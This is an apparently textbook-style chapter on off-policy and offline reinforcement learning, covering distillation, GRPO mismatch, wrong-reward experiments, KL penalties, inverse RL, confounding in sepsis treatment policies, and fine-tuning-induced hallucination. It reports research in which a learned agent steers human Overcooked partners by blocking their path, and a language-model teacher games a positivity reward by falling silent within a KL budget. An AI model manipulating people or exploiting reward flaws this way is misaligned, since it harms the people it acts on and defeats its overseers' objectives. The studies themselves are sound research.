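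A more capable teacher doesn't always produce a better student. The base version of Qwen3-8B outscored the older Qwen2.5-7B on both mathematics and other abilities. But when the older model learned from it, the older model's mathematics score fell from 26.1 to 24.2 and its score for other abilities fell from 49.8 to 47.1. When the teacher was a copy of the older model trained with reinforcement learning, the student reached 32.3 in mathematics and kept almost all its other abilities. Xu and colleagues suggest that different base models differ in many areas besides mathematics, and that training a student to match the other model's preferences changes it in all these areas at once.

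### When a model's own text is off-policy

Even a model that trains only on its own attempts often learns off-policy. To save time, many systems keep generating text while training continues. In the training run for *Avalon-M1* (2026), a group of attempts could begin under one version of the model and finish several updates later. Other systems split a large batch of attempts across several updates, so from the second update on, the text comes from an older policy.

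GRPO corrects for this with an importance ratio for each token, and usually limits the effect of ratios outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, much as Retrace and V-trace cap theirs. This doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell with every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. However, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that even very old attempts contain useful information. The damage came from updates that lower the probability of text the current model was already unlikely to write.

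Text can also be off-policy when the model that generated it has the same weights as the model being trained. Developers often use one program to generate text quickly and another to calculate the updates. The two programs round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this is a bigger problem in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts and change all the later calculations.

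Yu and colleagues show that the ratio of the training program's probability p to the generating program's probability is

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where e^ε is the ratio of the odds that the two programs give the token. If the training program's odds are twice as high, k is 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99 and 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap on k therefore mostly affects tokens the model is unsure about, even when the underlying discrepancy is the same. The exact ratio would make the updates very noisy, so Yu and colleagues instead cap it at about 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant, so the cap is tighter for more confident predictions. On three mixture-of-experts models, this gave higher average scores in mathematics than the other corrections tested.

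Developers can also remove the cause of the discrepancy. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that a more precise number format almost eliminates it. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that, with several updates per batch, stable training of a mixture-of-experts model required both limiting the ratios and reusing the experts recorded for each token during generation. *Avalon-M1*'s developers used a single program and one set of weights for both generation and training. But *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that consistent arithmetic doesn't help with text that an earlier version of the model wrote.

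## Does the learner take on the demonstrator's aims and caution?

People who demonstrate a task usually care about more than the reward used to train the learner. Suppose the can-collecting robot's operator usually steers around a desk where a colleague is working, which takes four extra steps. The reward covers only cans and rescues. A clone will usually take the detour too, because it copies the operator. But if the log includes a few runs straight past the desk, Q-learning will assign the direct route a higher value because it collects the same cans sooner, and the robot will drive past the desk every time. The operator's concern for the colleague doesn't directly affect the policy, because it is not part of the reward.

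The operator's caution can still affect the robot indirectly. If the operator never drove past the desk, the log contains no evidence about that route, and a pessimistic learner will avoid it. The robot then takes the detour because the direct route is unfamiliar, not because driving past the desk would disturb someone. Experiments with deliberately wrong rewards show how strong this effect can be.

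### Training with the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in existing datasets with zeros, random values between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They then trained five offline methods on the altered datasets: IQL, CQL, the Decision Transformer, and two provably pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI. The tests covered 15 datasets from simulated walking and running robots and 15 tasks for a simulated robot arm, and took about 16,000 training runs.

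The table shows ATAC's scores on five of the datasets, measured by the true reward, on a scale where an expert scores about 100.

| Robot and source of the data | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged, partly trained policy | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Two-legged, partly trained policy | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| One-legged, many different policies | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
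| "Half-cheetah", partly trained and expert policies | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| "Half-cheetah", expert policy | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On the first dataset, all three wrong rewards gave better results than both cloning and the true reward. The true reward encourages the one-legged robot to stay upright and move forward, so the negated reward penalises both. Yet the policy trained on the negated reward stayed upright for an average of 998 out of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 541 for the clone and 457 for the policy that produced the data.

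### Why the robot stays upright

Pessimism and a gap in the data together explain this result. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the steps in which the one-legged and two-legged robots fell. A fall therefore leads outside the data, where a pessimistic learner assumes the worst outcome.

Suppose the negated reward is −0.9 for each upright step and never below −1, and γ = 0.99. Hopping forever is then worth −0.9/(1 − 0.99) = −90. The learner gives anything outside the data, including a fall, the lowest possible value, −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. It therefore values hopping for ten steps and then falling at about −99, so it keeps hopping. A learner that could practise would discover that a fall ends the penalties and learn to fall at once.

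Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". In this case the caution came from the algorithm and from the researchers' decision to delete the falls, not from the demonstrator, which fell often.

The way people record data can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while the others ran to the end of the episode. A robot that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The learner used pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts a larger penalty where an estimate is less certain, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The learner also treated any recording shorter than a full episode as having the lowest return. It learned the same policy from all three wrong rewards and reached the key, while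 a policy cloned from the recordings failed. The longest recordings were the successful ones, so preferring long recordings was enough to learn to reach the key.

The half-cheetah, a running robot, lacks this pattern because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, whether the run is good or bad. With wrong rewards, ATAC did worse than cloning on the mixed dataset. It did well on the expert dataset because almost any policy that stays within expert data is good.

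Varied data also weakened the effect. Kumar and colleagues found that noisy data helped a learner with the right reward, because it could learn from failures what to avoid. But when the reward is wrong, more varied data give the learner more ways to do the task badly while staying within the data, as in the third row of the table.

The other methods were less consistent. On the two-legged robot's partly trained data, CQL scored 81.4 with the original data and 2.0 with zero rewards. But *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* also reports a score of 2.1 for CQL with the true rewards after the falls were deleted, so the wrong rewards were probably not the main cause of the low score. In the robot-arm tasks, ATAC inserted a peg in 83% to 92% of trials with wrong rewards, compared with 58% for cloning. But it opened a drawer in only 35% of trials with zero rewards, compared with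 88% for cloning.

The true reward also influenced these results. For each dataset and each kind of reward, Li and colleagues chose up to two settings per method by running the policies and measuring their true scores. Someone without the true reward couldn't have done this.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that policies trained on zero or constant rewards often scored well on the same collection of datasets, but not in a maze where the robot had to travel to randomly chosen goals. Good scores on benchmarks where such rewards suffice are therefore weak evidence that a method uses rewards well. For this reason, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports, for every task, the score of a policy trained on zero rewards as a baseline for judging learned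 rewards.

### When either the reward or the data is right

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner can do well with a wrong reward if the data meets two conditions. The data must include every state and action that the best policy would reach, and it must have a *positive bias*. For a given set of wrong rewards, this bias depends on the policies that stay within the data and earn nearly as much wrong reward as possible there. If even the worst of these policies falls short of the best true return by at most ε, the learned policy will fall short by about ε, plus an error that shrinks as the learner becomes more pessimistic and the dataset grows.

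Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is right or the data have a positive bias. The term comes from estimators used in off-policy evaluation. Their proof does not account for how hard it is in practice to find a policy that stays within the data.

The theory also implies that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy will probably be safe. To test this, Li and colleagues took 16 simulated navigation datasets, deleted every step with a safety cost and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised safety method for each task did so on 7. On the four tasks that involved circling, however, ATAC's cost was about three to six times the limit.

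This could be useful where it would be wrong to collect examples of failure, such as harm to patients. But Li and colleagues warn that bias in a dataset, such as social prejudice, may conflict with the user's intention, and then even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour. If a bank's log contains no loans to people from a certain district, a pessimistic learner will avoid lending there, and changing the rewards in the log won't correct this. The learner can't distinguish between actions that are missing because they were dangerous, because nobody thought of them, or because the demonstrators were prejudiced.

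### Influencing a human partner

A learner that stays close to the data can also find strategies the demonstrators didn't use, because it can join recorded steps in a new order. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) used this to train programs that change what a human partner does. They worked with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together.

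Hong and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing. In 20 recordings, both players had the usual goal of delivering as many soups as possible. In another five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, and the other didn't know this. Each recording lasted 1,200 steps. They then changed the rewards in the recordings to suit new tasks. In one kitchen, a soup counted double if the program's human partner delivered it, and in another if it contained only tomatoes. They trained a policy on the relabelled recordings with CQL and tested it with ten people, in 30 games for each kitchen and method.

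The offline learner scored higher than a policy cloned from all the recordings, a policy cloned from the best ten, and a program trained in a simulator by playing with copies of itself. In one game, it put a plate on the counter near its partner and left to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues confirmed that this manoeuvre never appeared in the recordings. But people had sometimes picked up a plate by mistake and put it down, and they had sometimes used a plate that was already nearby. The learner combined these two behaviours, much as Q-learning joined the routes through M in the earlier example.

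In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues tried to change the partner's strategy for longer. Tomato soups counted double in both kitchens, but in the recordings only one of the two players knew this. They added a network that summarises the partner's current strategy from recent steps and passes the summary to the policy. The program learned to block its partner's way to the onions until the partner seemed to be going for tomatoes.

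This version earned more reward than plain offline learning and more than a version that only remembered recent steps. To find out why, Hong and colleagues also paired the programs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the program did. All the methods then did about equally well, which suggests that the advantage came from changing the human's behaviour. In games with people, reward was also much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100.

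This is limited evidence about influence in everyday life, because it comes from only ten participants and a simple game. But it shows that a learner can acquire a strategy that increases its reward even if no demonstrator used that strategy. The players in the first experiment had not tried to steer each other, but nothing in the reward discouraged steering. CQL's pessimism did not prevent it either, since each part of the strategy resembled something in the data. Hong and colleagues call such influence "a double-edged sword" because it can help people who lack information but can harm them if the program has the wrong objective. They give the example of recommendation systems that lead people to waste time on social media.

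### Staying close to a human-like policy

Another way to preserve a demonstrator's caution is to penalise the learner for acting unlike a person. The developer first trains a *base policy* π₀ to imitate people, and then trains a policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

The second term is the reverse KL divergence, as in distillation, with the base policy in the teacher's place. A larger β keeps the two policies closer together. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this objective, which gives each response y a probability proportional to

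π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

where R(y) is its reward. If the base policy gives a response no probability at all, no reward can make the learner choose it. But a very small probability offers much less protection. Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million and earns 20 more than any other. With β = 1, the exponential multiplies its relative weight by about 485 million, so the learner chooses it 99.8% of the time.

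Researchers have used such penalties to make simulated cars drive more like people. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) trains cars by having them drive among one another and penalizing them for departing from a policy cloned from recorded driving. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does this for 20 billion steps and applies the penalty in the states the learner itself reaches.

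This second method uses the forward divergence, KL(π₀‖π), which is a much weaker safeguard than KL(π‖π₀) against actions that people rarely take. Suppose that, of two possible actions, the base policy takes one only once in a million times and the learner takes it half the time. Then KL(π₀‖π) is 0.69, while KL(π‖π₀) is 6.2. A developer who wants to rule out actions that people would never take should therefore prefer KL(π‖π₀).

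### The weakness of an imitated standard

Even in the stricter direction, the penalty compares the learner with an imitation of a person rather than with the person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the penalty unreliable for a very capable learner.

Suppose an imitator gives a probability of one in a thousand to an action that the person it models would never take. The imitator is still a good model of the person, and a learner that matches it exactly incurs no penalty. But the learner's divergence from the person is infinite, because the learner sometimes takes an action the person never would. A small divergence of the learner from the imitator and a small divergence of the person from the imitator therefore don't guarantee a small divergence of the learner from the person.

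A well-calibrated imitator will make many such errors in unfamiliar situations, because it has too little evidence to rule actions out. Cohen and colleagues prove a result about an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For any explanation of the recorded behaviour, there is a slightly longer one in which the person behaves the same way until some new event happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the event, so no amount of data from before it can distinguish them.

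If the added rule takes 20 bits to write, the longer explanation has at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original explanation's weight. After the event, the learner can therefore switch to maximising reward with a total penalty of about 20 bits (14 *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms) for all its later actions combined. With more training data, simple events that have never happened before become harder to find, but the required penalty rises extremely slowly.

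No real system is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. The model wrote the student's side of a conversation, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive, and an empty reply received a neutral 0.5. The teacher had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens, instead of a fixed β.

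With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The teacher used most of the 20 nats in its first few replies. Once the conversation contained several silences, the original model also gave further silence a high probability, so continuing used very few nats. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared the conversations and chose the original teacher over the 20-nat one in 89% of pairs and over the 10-nat one in 85%. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, and at 20 nats it was more frequent.

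A budget of 10 nats allows a learner to behave consistently in a way that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even this proportion of real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the learner was further from real people than from the base model's imitation of them. The experiment supports the claim that a learner can use few nats to amplify simple behaviour that people rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising plans are simple enough to require few nats.

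Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose one model has the operator searching 80% of the time and recharging 20%, and another has 60% and 40%. The imitator searches 60% of the time, recharges 20%, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If one of the models is correct, the imitator gives no action a higher probability than the person would. A learner that stays within a divergence budget measured against this imitator then also stays within the budget measured against the person. But nobody knows how to compute a good imitator of this kind for a large system, so there are no experiments with it.

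Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. The objection in the 2024 paper is to maximising a reward on top of an imitation, not to pure imitation.

### How much should a learner resemble people?

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that its remedy works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thought that rewards might apply to new situations better than examples of behaviour do, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria as good even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A third doubted this, because anyone who can extend past rewards to a new situation can probably extend past behaviour to it too. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the first objection. They expect their method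 to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best an AI could achieve.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the ordinary penalty mostly affects individual sentences, so a model could write natural prose while carrying out a plan that exploits a flaw in its reward. The post is more hopeful about training methods that change a policy only a little at a time. A model trained this way would be unlikely to try a bizarre strategy for the first time just because it predicts a high reward. The silent teacher shows that many small changes can still add up to a strange strategy, at least when the strategy is simple and the model comes across it during training.

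One suggestion in the replies to Cohen and colleagues is to compare the learner with people at several levels, such as single words and a summary of the whole conversation. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student" would look unusual even if each silence seemed likely after the previous one. Nobody in the discussion had tested this suggestion.

### Inferring the demonstrator's aims

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is meant to transfer the demonstrator's aims rather than copy their actions. It infers a reward that would explain the actions, then trains a policy on that reward. The policy could pursue the same aims in a new environment, where the demonstrator's exact actions might fail.

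Inferring a demonstrator's aims from their actions requires an assumption about how the actions follow from the aims. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes three common ones. The simplest is that the demonstrator always acts optimally. The second allows for some randomness by assuming that the demonstrator maximises the return plus a bonus for choosing actions more randomly. The third is that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β here measures how random their choices are.

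The choice of assumption determines what counts as a mistake. When the battery was low, the can-collecting robot's operator chose searching four times as often as recharging, although recharging returned more. Under the third assumption, searching must have been worth β ln 4, or about 1.4β, more to the operator than recharging. If the operator had misjudged the battery, this method would treat the mistake as an aim. Under the first assumption, the operator must have valued both actions equally, which is also wrong.

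Even with the right assumption and unlimited demonstrations, many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal. More plausible rewards can also fit the same behaviour. The operator's detour around the desk fits a penalty for disturbing a colleague, but it also fits a bonus for driving along the window. Both rewards lead to the same route in the old office. If the colleague moves to a desk by the window, the robot avoids the window under the first reward and drives past the colleague under the second.

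Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing ways of choosing among these rewards into three groups. Some accept any reward that fits, which works only if that reward is close to the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The rest choose the policy that does best on average over the rewards that fit.

An average over rewards depends on how likely each reward is assumed to be before any demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some demonstrator policies more likely than others from the start, and they propose a weighting that avoids this. Because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, the policy that does best on average is also the best policy for the average reward, and they derive a formula for that reward. In the office, the average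 would include both the penalty for disturbing a colleague and the bonus for the window. A few recordings with the desk somewhere else could distinguish the two, but more recordings with the desk in its old place wouldn't.

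## What goes wrong when the demonstrator knew something the record does not show?

A demonstrator often acts on information that nobody recorded. For example, a doctor may choose a treatment after seeing how a patient breathes, but the hospital's database may not include that observation. This information is a *hidden confounder* if it influenced both the choice and the outcome. A learner that compares outcomes may then credit or blame the treatment for differences between patients that existed before they were treated. Copying the doctor's choices is also unreliable, because the learner can't tell from the record when the treatment was appropriate.

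### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half the patients with a certain disease have a severe form. Doctors can see which patients have it and usually treat them, but the record contains only the treatment and whether the patient survived.

| Patients | Share the doctors treat | Survival with treatment | Survival without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| Mild | 10% | 95% | 90% |

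Out of every 100 patients, the doctors treat 45 severe and 5 mild ones. The survival rate in this group is (45 × 60% + 5 × 95%)/50 = 63.5%. The other 50 patients include only 5 severe ones, and the survival rate among all 50 is 84%. The treatment helps both kinds of patient, but it looks harmful in the record because the treated patients were sicker to begin with.

A learner that compares the two rates will stop treating anyone, and 60% of its patients will survive. The doctors achieved 73.75%, and treating everyone would have achieved 77.5%. Even a clone, which would treat half the patients without knowing which were severe, would achieve 68.75%.

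More data doesn't help, because a million records would only make the rates of 63.5% and 84% more precise and the learner more confident in the wrong policy. Pessimism doesn't help either, because both actions are common in the log. Importance sampling that uses the same 50% chance of treatment for every patient gives an estimate that 84% of patients would survive if nobody received treatment, when the true figure is 60%.

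### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn better sepsis treatment from doctors' records. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but the best doses are uncertain.

Komorowski and colleagues divided 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital into four-hour blocks and used 48 measurements to sort the blocks into 750 states. Five dose levels for each of the two types of treatment gave 25 possible actions. They estimated from the records how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, then calculated the policy with the highest expected score in this model, where survival for 90 days earned 100 points and death −100. They repeated this with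 500 different groupings of the data and chose the policy with the highest lower bound on its estimated value.

In a test on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, weighted importance sampling gave the policy a median value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations. However, a hidden confounder could also produce this last result, since doctors may give unusual doses mainly to patients who are doing badly.

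Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. Similarly, the estimate in the severity example is 84% for no treatment and 73.75% for the doctors. Jeter and colleagues also objected that importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated very differently from the doctors. Difficult cases can therefore drop out of the policy's score while still lowering the doctors' score.

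Another criticism is that averaging over four-hour blocks can hide the reason for a treatment from the learner. If a patient's blood pressure falls and a vasopressor restores it within the same block, the summary may show normal pressure and a vasopressor, even though the original record included the fall. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version with one-hour blocks and 5,366 patients, it recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

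Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug policy scored well because only the healthiest patients had received no drugs. They argued that their own policy didn't have this bias, because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They also dismissed the single patient as a cherry-picked case from a different model. Their reply shows that the AI Clinician didn't simply withhold treatment. But they also conceded that the evaluation overrated one policy because of which patients had received which treatment. The AI Clinician's own score could contain a less obvious error of the same kind. They stressed that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

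In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found signs of the severity problem in the same Boston database. When they grouped patients by ordinary similarity, some states mixed patients in septic shock, a more dangerous stage of sepsis, with patients who were not in shock. Within these states, doctors gave much more vasopressor to the patients in shock, so they were using information that the state left out. Mixing the two groups biases a learner towards less treatment for all of them. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to measurements associated with treatment and survival, but some mixed states remained.

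Liu and colleagues' learner rated 69.9% of the doctors' actions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. That confidence accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for missing information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who have information the learner lacks may get better results even if their policy has a lower estimated value.

### Recent clinical policies

Severity can distort an evaluation even when it is in the record. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used CQL and other offline methods to choose drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The main reward depended on how disabled a patient was three months later. Under one version of the reward, the CQL policy had a statistically significant estimated advantage of 0.0101 over the doctors (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used a separate model to predict each patient's reward from their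 condition on admission, and subtracted the prediction from the reward. The advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer significant.

In theory, subtracting such a prediction lowers the value of both policies equally, so the difference between them should stay the same. The change therefore suggests that the original estimates hadn't fully adjusted for severity. However, Rhee also removed an extra penalty for death from the reward, which may explain part of the change. The original advantage was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters clinically.

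The most prominent recent sepsis policy decides only when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained it on 3,608 patients in California and ran the main tests on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%. After adjusting for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the rule recommended.

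The record didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, adds that the program had neither heart ultrasound results nor a measure of how quickly colour returned to a patient's skin after pressure. Doctors may use both when deciding whether to start vasopressin. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) attributes differences in survival mainly to how ill patients were when they started the drug, not to the exact timing.

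Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value*, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a common outcome, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly √0.81 = 0.9, and the inverse of that, 1.11, gives an E-value of 1.46. A hidden factor could explain the result if its risk ratios with death and with following the rule were each at least 1.46. In the severity example, severe patients are nine times as likely as mild ones to receive treatment, and seven times as likely to die without it.

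In two checks, comparisons that should have shown no effect showed none, which supports the result. But the link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

Kalimouttou and colleagues didn't test their rule on new patients, and nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of a sepsis policy learned from doctors' records. Researchers have instead tested how doctors respond to advice from such policies. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician's suggestions for 24 patient scenarios, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also studied intensive-care doctors' choices. These experiments can't show whether patients would live longer if doctors followed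 the advice.

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested a related policy in a trial of 16 patients. A program trained on hospital records recommended their insulin doses. The patients' blood sugar improved, but the trial had no comparison group.

Good retrospective results may also not justify starting a trial. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in simulations that grouping records into fixed time blocks can produce policies that perform badly when decisions are made at irregular times. Evaluating those policies on records grouped the same way doesn't detect this problem.

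### Copying an effect instead of a cause

Imitation has a related problem when the record contains a by-product of the demonstrator's decision. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the light may learn to brake whenever the light is on, without learning to look for pedestrians. When the clone drives, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone may never brake.

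A clone trained on recordings of a driver may learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, even though braking turns on the light. "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" calls this *causal confusion*. Testing the clone on more recordings of the same driver wouldn't reveal the error, because the light predicts braking in those recordings too. In the paper's experiments with Atari games, clones trained on images that showed the player's previous action generally played worse than clones trained without it. A policy with memory can face the same problem because its history may reveal the demonstrator's last action, which is often the same as the next one.

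De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could work with different subsets of its inputs. They then found out which inputs it should use by trying these subsets in the game or by asking an expert about selected states. A fixed log isn't enough for this method, because it requires access to either the game or an expert.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A clone can also draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. Suppose the doctors in the severity example decide every hour whether to treat, again with probability 0.9 for severe patients and 0.1 for mild ones. In the record, a patient treated in the first hour has a 90% chance of being severe, so that patient's chance of treatment in the second hour is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A clone that sees the treatment history will learn this pattern correctly.

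When the clone makes the decisions, it has no information about how ill the patient is, so it treats in the first hour with probability 0.5. If it does treat, it treats again in the second hour with probability 0.82. Yet the illness is still as likely to be mild as severe, because the clone's first choice did not depend on severity. After three treatments in a row, the clone treats again with probability about 0.9, as a doctor would if the illness were known to be severe.

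Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyse such mistakes in *Shaking the foundations* and call them "auto-suggestive delusions". A doctor's action gives a program evidence of what the doctor knew, but the program can't learn anything new from its own choice of action. When the program acts, it should learn only from what happens afterwards, such as a change in the patient's condition.

Ortega and colleagues show that a learner can learn this distinction if it acts for itself during training while an expert labels each step, much as in DAgger. The earlier actions then come from the learner and don't reveal what the expert knew, so it learns to rely on its observations instead.

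### When the writer knew more than the model

The same problem can arise when language models learn from text. A biographer may look up someone's date of birth before writing it down, but the text contains only the date. If a model hasn't learned this date elsewhere, training on the sentence teaches it to state a specific date confidently without looking it up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the proportion of answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had known before. Stopping training early avoided much of this damage.

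Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, changed the answers to unfamiliar training questions. When those answers were specific, the model tended to give specific answers to new questions it couldn't answer, and when they were "I don't know", it tended to say that instead. This is strong evidence that demonstrations influence how a model responds when it lacks knowledge, although false statements also have other causes, such as errors in the training text.

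Models can also build on their own false statements. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked models questions such as whether a number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer and then invented a false justification for it. When the researchers presented these justifications separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. This fits Ortega and colleagues' account, in which a model treats its first answer as if a knowledgeable writer had written it, but the models may instead have learned to keep their answers consistent.

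Rewards can teach a model when to say "I don't know", because they depend on the model's own answers rather than on what a writer knew. But a wrong answer must score lower than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many tests score the two the same, so a model never does worse by guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, guessing improves the score on average only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

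### What can replace the missing information?

The simplest remedy is to record more. If the log included severity, a learner could compare patients of equal severity and would find that treatment helps both severe and mild cases. Knowing each patient's true probability of treatment would also be enough, because importance sampling could then give the right weights. For language models, developers can include the writer's sources in the training examples, so the model learns to take facts from a document.

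But people can't always explain what influenced them, and nobody can be sure that a record is complete. If the doctors treated every severe patient and no mild ones, recording severity would show the lack of coverage but not fix it. Adding information can also make imitation worse, as in the brake light example.

An analyst can also assume a limit on the confounding and calculate the range of possible results. In the severity example, suppose no kind of patient is more than twice as common in one treatment group as in the other. Of the treated patients, 36.5% died. If the untreated patients had been treated, at least half that percentage, or 18.25%, would have died, so at most 81.75% would have survived. Since the two groups are the same size, survival if everyone were treated would be at most (63.5% + 81.75%)/2, or about 73%.

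| Assumed limit on the difference between groups | Survival if all receive treatment | Survival if none do |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as common | 48–73% | 76–88% |
| Nine times as common | 35–80% | 47–91% |

With a limit of two, the analyst would confidently stop the treatment, because the worst estimate without treatment is better than the best estimate with it. But severe patients are nine times as common among the treated. With a limit of nine, the ranges contain the true values of 77.5% and 60%, but they overlap so much that the analyst can't tell which policy is better. The analyst also can't determine from the data alone which limit is right.

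The ranges get wider over a series of decisions. If the probability of each action could be wrong by a factor of two, the weight of a ten-step trajectory could be wrong by a factor of 1,024. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues found that even a little confounding at every step can badly distort an evaluation (*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, 2020). Their method gives useful bounds when confounding affects only one decision.

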